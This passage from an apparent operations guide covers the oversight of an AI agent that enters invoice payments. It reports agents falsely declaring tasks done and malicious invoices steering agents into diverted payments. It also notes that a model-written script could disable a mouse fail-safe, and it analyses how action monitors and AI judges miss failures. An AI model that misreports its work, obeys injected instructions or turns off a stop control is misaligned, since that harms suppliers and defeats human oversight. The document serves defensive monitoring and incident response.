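| Requester | The clerk, who started the batch at 08:02 |
| Agent identity | The agent's own payment account, with the versions of the model and the loop |
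| Screen before | Stored image, 09:14:07 |
| Requested action | Left click at (512, 742) |
| Target found by the check | Button "Save" in the payment entry window |
| Values on the form | Delta Office Supplies, account ending 4471, €800, reference 2291 |
| Check result | Allowed: supplier on file, order matches, no earlier payment for this invoice |
| Screen after | Stored image, 09:14:09 |
| Outcome | One new entry, number 88213, with the same values; no supplier record changed |
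| Approval | None needed to save; the clerk released entry 88213 at 10:31 |

The model version matters because an upgrade can change how the agent behaves. The loop should write these records to storage that the agent's desktop cannot access, and leave out any password the agent types.

A product's own logs can also have gaps. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, found that Copilot Studio failed to log four types of administrative action from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including changes to how agents were shared and how users signed in. Microsoft had fixed this by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four types were again missing from the logs. The office can test for such gaps by changing a setting and checking that the change appears in the log. It also helps to have a second, independent log. Microsoft records the sign-ins of agents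 with Entra identities in Entra itself, so the office could spot a sign-in at a time when no batch was running.

### Checking the result in the payment program

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a screen-controlling agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard test. The agent scored above the human reference, but 64 of the 331 times it said it was done, about one in five, it was wrong. Those false claims accounted for 64 of its 71 failures. It never used the option to declare failure in about 9,100 calls to the model. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception.

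Part of the reason is that agents accept what the screen shows. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that made plausible clicks and declared success without checking that a file had been exported or a change saved. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues tested this by altering websites so that the obvious route to a goal failed. In one type of alteration, the site reported success but saved nothing, and six browser agents failed 70% of those runs. Across all the alterations, 75% of their failures ended with the agent declaring the run finished when a required change was missing.

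Those six agents read the page's text, while three others worked only from screenshots. Among the screenshot agents, 57% of failures took another form, such as repeating an action without making progress. The invoice agent could fail either way, so the office needs to watch for both false success and a stuck agent.

Anthropic suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. This probably prevents some errors, but the model is still checking its own work from the same screen. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome, and its visitor badge example reads the finished badge from the page before reporting success.

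Yin and colleagues score a run by comparing the website's stored data with a list of changes the agent must make and a list of data it must leave alone. The same method works for a payment. After each "Save", the office's code should use a read-only login to look up the invoice number in the payment program's database. It should find exactly one new entry with the right supplier, account, amount and reference, and no change to any supplier's record. If other software can't read the old program's database, the code could export a payment list or reopen the saved entry instead of trusting the confirmation message.

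The code has to match the entries one by one, because comparing totals at the end of the day can miss errors. If the agent misses one €800 invoice and pays another €800 invoice twice, the program will still show 50 payments and the correct total.

Some operators may prefer to have a second AI model judge the screenshots. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with human labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. On one set of runs, two earlier judges marked 45% and 22% of the failures as successes. Their own judge did so for 1% of the failures on that set and 8% on another, but it also rejected nearly a third of the real successes. They added a separate search for side effects, such as a warranty the user never asked for, because a list of success criteria cannot cover everything an agent might do.

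An AI judge is also less likely to pass a failed run if it looks inside the application. On OSWorld tasks, *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that a judge that did so wrongly passed 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for one that relied on a vision model. Both rates would be too high for payments, where ordinary code can compare the numbers exactly. AI judges make more sense for tasks with no exact answer to look up.

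### What security software can see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It monitors programs and files for signs of an attack and can raise an alarm or block a program while the attack is under way. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept out the security software, which could detect only a single opaque process.

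Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators export Cowork's event logs, though it concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring". Administrators fetch the logs after the fact, so an invoice agent working overnight could enter every payment in the batch before anyone checks them. Records can also go unread for months, as happened with the records of intrusions during Anthropic's own test runs.

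In Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft Defender can run on the Cloud PC if the customer has the right licence. Microsoft says Defender detects and blocks threats in real time, evaluates the agent's tool calls before they run, and raises alerts for behaviour such as data theft or leaked credentials. These protections go further than those in Microsoft's general security overview. However, Microsoft doesn't explain how Defender would judge a click at screen coordinates such as (512, 742), so a customer should not assume that it can recognise a bad payment.

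The accounts office controls its own Windows virtual machine, so it can install its usual security software there. It will need to add an allowlist entry for the software to send alerts over the network. An attacker with administrator rights might be able to switch the software off, so the office should also treat it as an alert when the machine stops reporting.

### When the log shows only a valid action

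Even a complete log may show no sign of an attack, because a hijacked agent can stay within its own permissions. Anthropic warns that once malicious content has steered an agent into leaking data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", and that no signal remains to find. It therefore prefers to inspect content before the model reads it.

For a screen-controlling agent this seems slightly too pessimistic, provided the operator keeps the right material. The screenshot of a malicious invoice shows the instruction that the agent followed, and so does the original PDF. The difficulty is knowing which of the day's screenshots to look at. Several signals could point the office to the right one:

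| Signal | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The supplier paid is not the one that sent the invoice | A diverted payment |
| The action check refused a click outside the usual screens | The agent was following another task |
| The proxy blocked a connection or a name lookup | An attempt to send data out |
| One invoice took far more actions than the others | A stuck agent, or extra steps that an invoice asked for |
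| The agent's account signed in outside a batch | Someone else has its password or token |
| The agent opened a decoy supplier record that no invoice mentions | It was searching for data it did not need |

The first signal is the most useful for payments, because it concerns the result and doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instruction. The second and third should alert a person immediately, since a properly designed invoice task should almost never trigger them.

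### How well automatic monitors work

An operator can also have another model check whether each proposed action serves the user's task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,264 actions labelled by people, 1,000 of them off-task. The paper's best detector caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Often only about half the alarms from two older methods were correct. Detectors caught actions that followed an attacker's instructions more easily than the agent's own mistakes.

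The 89.9% would be much lower in an ordinary office, where off-task actions would be far rarer than the 44% in the test. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 86 of the 1,264 good actions, or 6.8%. At that rate, an invoice agent that takes 2,000 actions on a day without any attack would trigger about 136 false alarms. The number could be lower if routine clicks are easier to judge than those in the test, but a clerk could not investigate anything close to 136 alarms a day.

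Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by sending each alarm back to the agent, with an explanation, so that it can propose a different action. In live tests against injections, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent. Claude's success rate on ordinary tasks changed little, and that of OpenAI's agent rose somewhat. The monitor added an average of 7.2 seconds per action, or four hours over 2,000 actions, which might be tolerable for a job that runs overnight. The attacks came from an existing test set, so the results are little evidence of how well the monitor would stop an attacker who designs an invoice to get past it.

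Kumar and colleagues built a cheaper alarm that watches for runs that are going wrong and makes no extra calls to a language model. It gives each step a score for signs of trouble, such as the agent writing that it is going in circles, and keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + step score − 0.5)

A series of odd steps pushes the total over the threshold and sets off the alarm, but the effect of a single odd step soon fades. The alarm caught only 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. If each of the office's 50 daily payments counted as a run, that would mean about three false alarms a day, which a clerk could handle. The study did not test attacks.

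### Where copies of the screenshots go

Every screenshot may contain more than the task requires. *MaskClaw* (2026) lists private messages, account identifiers, medical records and financial tables among the things that agents' screenshots can expose. The invoice agent's 2,000 actions a day could produce about as many images, many of them showing suppliers' bank details. Copies end up in several places:

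| Copy | Who controls it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Images saved by the office's loop | The office | Until the office deletes them |
| Images sent to Anthropic | Anthropic | Set by its API retention terms; computer use qualifies for its zero-data-retention arrangement |
| Images sent to OpenAI | OpenAI | Setting `store` to false does not end every form of retention |
| Anything kept by a rented desktop | The rental firm | Set by the firm's own policy |
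| Detailed Copilot Studio logs | The customer | 7 days by default, or as long as the customer chooses |

*PriMobiBench* (2026), a study of privacy in phone agents, gives the example of cloud model services keeping such data for up to 30 days by default in the logs they use to detect abuse. Some stored conversations are kept longer. The office should check the retention terms in its own contract, because deleting its copy does not delete the provider's.

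Copilot Studio lets customers keep detailed logs without screenshots, but Microsoft notes that the agent's transcripts still store the screenshots. An administrator who chose this option for privacy reasons might wrongly believe that no images were kept.

The surest way to protect information on the screen is not to send it. *CAPED* (2026) describes a filter for phone agents that hides whatever the current task doesn't need before a screenshot leaves the device. In a small test, the filter substantially reduced leaks but made the agent somewhat less useful. The accounts office could more simply run the payment program full screen, with no other windows open. It might also cover the bank account field, which the agent doesn't need to see because the program fills it in from the supplier's record and ordinary code compares the numbers.

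Keeping evidence conflicts with limiting the personal data that is stored. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and some suppliers may be individuals trading under their own names. But a supplier may not complain about a missing payment for a month, and a seven-day log would be deleted by then. The log-keeping duty in the EU AI Act probably doesn't cover invoice payments, so the office has to decide for itself how long to keep records.

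A reasonable compromise is to keep the text record and the original PDF for as long as the accounting records. For each payment, the office could keep two images for 90 days, one of the invoice as the agent saw it and one of the saved entry, and delete the rest after a week. With 63 working days in three months, the office would keep 6,300 images for the full period instead of 126,000. The office also needs a way to suspend all deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident.

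### Limits and a stop control

OpenAI tells developers to limit a run's steps, time or cost and to support cancellation. Its sample loop stops at the limit with an error message instructing the developer to inspect the last result. Anthropic's sample loop returns the conversation the same way whether the model has finished or run out of turns, so a program that only waits for the loop to end could record an unfinished batch as complete.

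Both samples count the model's replies. The office should instead count the actions taken for each payment. If a payment normally takes 40 actions, the loop could set the invoice aside for the clerk after 80. Before starting the next invoice, the loop should check whether the agent had already saved an entry for the one it set aside.

The cost of a stuck agent can also grow faster than its number of steps. If the loop resends every earlier screenshot with each request, it sends 820 images (1 + 2 + … + 40) for a payment that takes 40 steps and 3,240 for one that takes 80. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which providers bill, so the 80-step payment would use at least 3.2 million tokens. Caching and dropping old images reduce the cost.

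Token use alone is a fairly good warning sign. Kumar and colleagues caught 34% of failures by watching only the token count, compared with 41% using their full set of signals, with the same allowance for false alarms. A small office could get much of the benefit from a simple token counter.

A person also needs a way to stop the agent immediately, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it. OpenAI's Python sample leaves one such safeguard under the model's control. PyAutoGUI has a fail-safe that stops a script when the mouse pointer moves into a corner of the screen. OpenAI only asks the model to keep it enabled, so a script written by the model could turn it off.

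The office should put the stop button on the clerk's own computer. The button should stop the loop from sending more actions, suspend the virtual machine from outside, and close the machine's network route. If a script had already started, stopping the loop alone would leave it running. The clerk should be free to press the button on suspicion alone, because a needless stop only delays the work. Before relying on the button, the office should test it while the agent is partway through an invoice.

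### Responding to an incident

Suppose the clerk notices at 10:40 that a payment of €4,800, released that morning, went to Harbour Print for an invoice that Delta Office Supplies had sent. Both are suppliers on file. The office could respond in this order:

1. Stop the loop and suspend the virtual machine. Shutting it down would erase what is in its memory. A second person should phone the bank straight away, because a recall is more likely to work before the recipient moves the money.
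2. Revoke the agent's access. This means disabling its accounts in the payment program and the supplier portal and ending any open sessions. Blocking it in Entra may take up to an hour to have full effect.
3. Preserve the evidence. The office should copy the suspended machine, save the proxy's records and the loop's screenshots, and turn off automatic deletion.
4. Trace what changed. The payment program can list everything the agent's account entered since the last batch that the office knows was correct. The office should also search for other invoices with similar text and read any notes that the agent keeps between sessions.
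5. Reverse the changes. A person should cancel the unreleased entries, correct altered records and delete any false notes. The agent should not do the repairs.
6. Notify those affected. Delta still needs its money, and other suppliers need to know if their details leaked. A leak of personal data may also have to go to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours under EU law. The provider may want the invoice to improve its defences.

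The third step is harder with a managed pool, because Microsoft resets the Cloud PC when the session ends. Once the loop stops, the customer has 30 minutes before the idle session closes and the evidence on the machine is lost. The customer could first block the agent's accounts in its business programs, then keep the session open with harmless requests while a supervisor copies the evidence. The customer should ask Microsoft in advance whether it can exempt a machine from the reset.

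Before restarting the agent, the office should run the saved invoice through it again, using a copy of the payment program with no connection to the bank. The office should repeat this test many times, because the same attack may work only some of the time, and confirm that the action check now blocks the payment even when the model follows the attacker's instruction.
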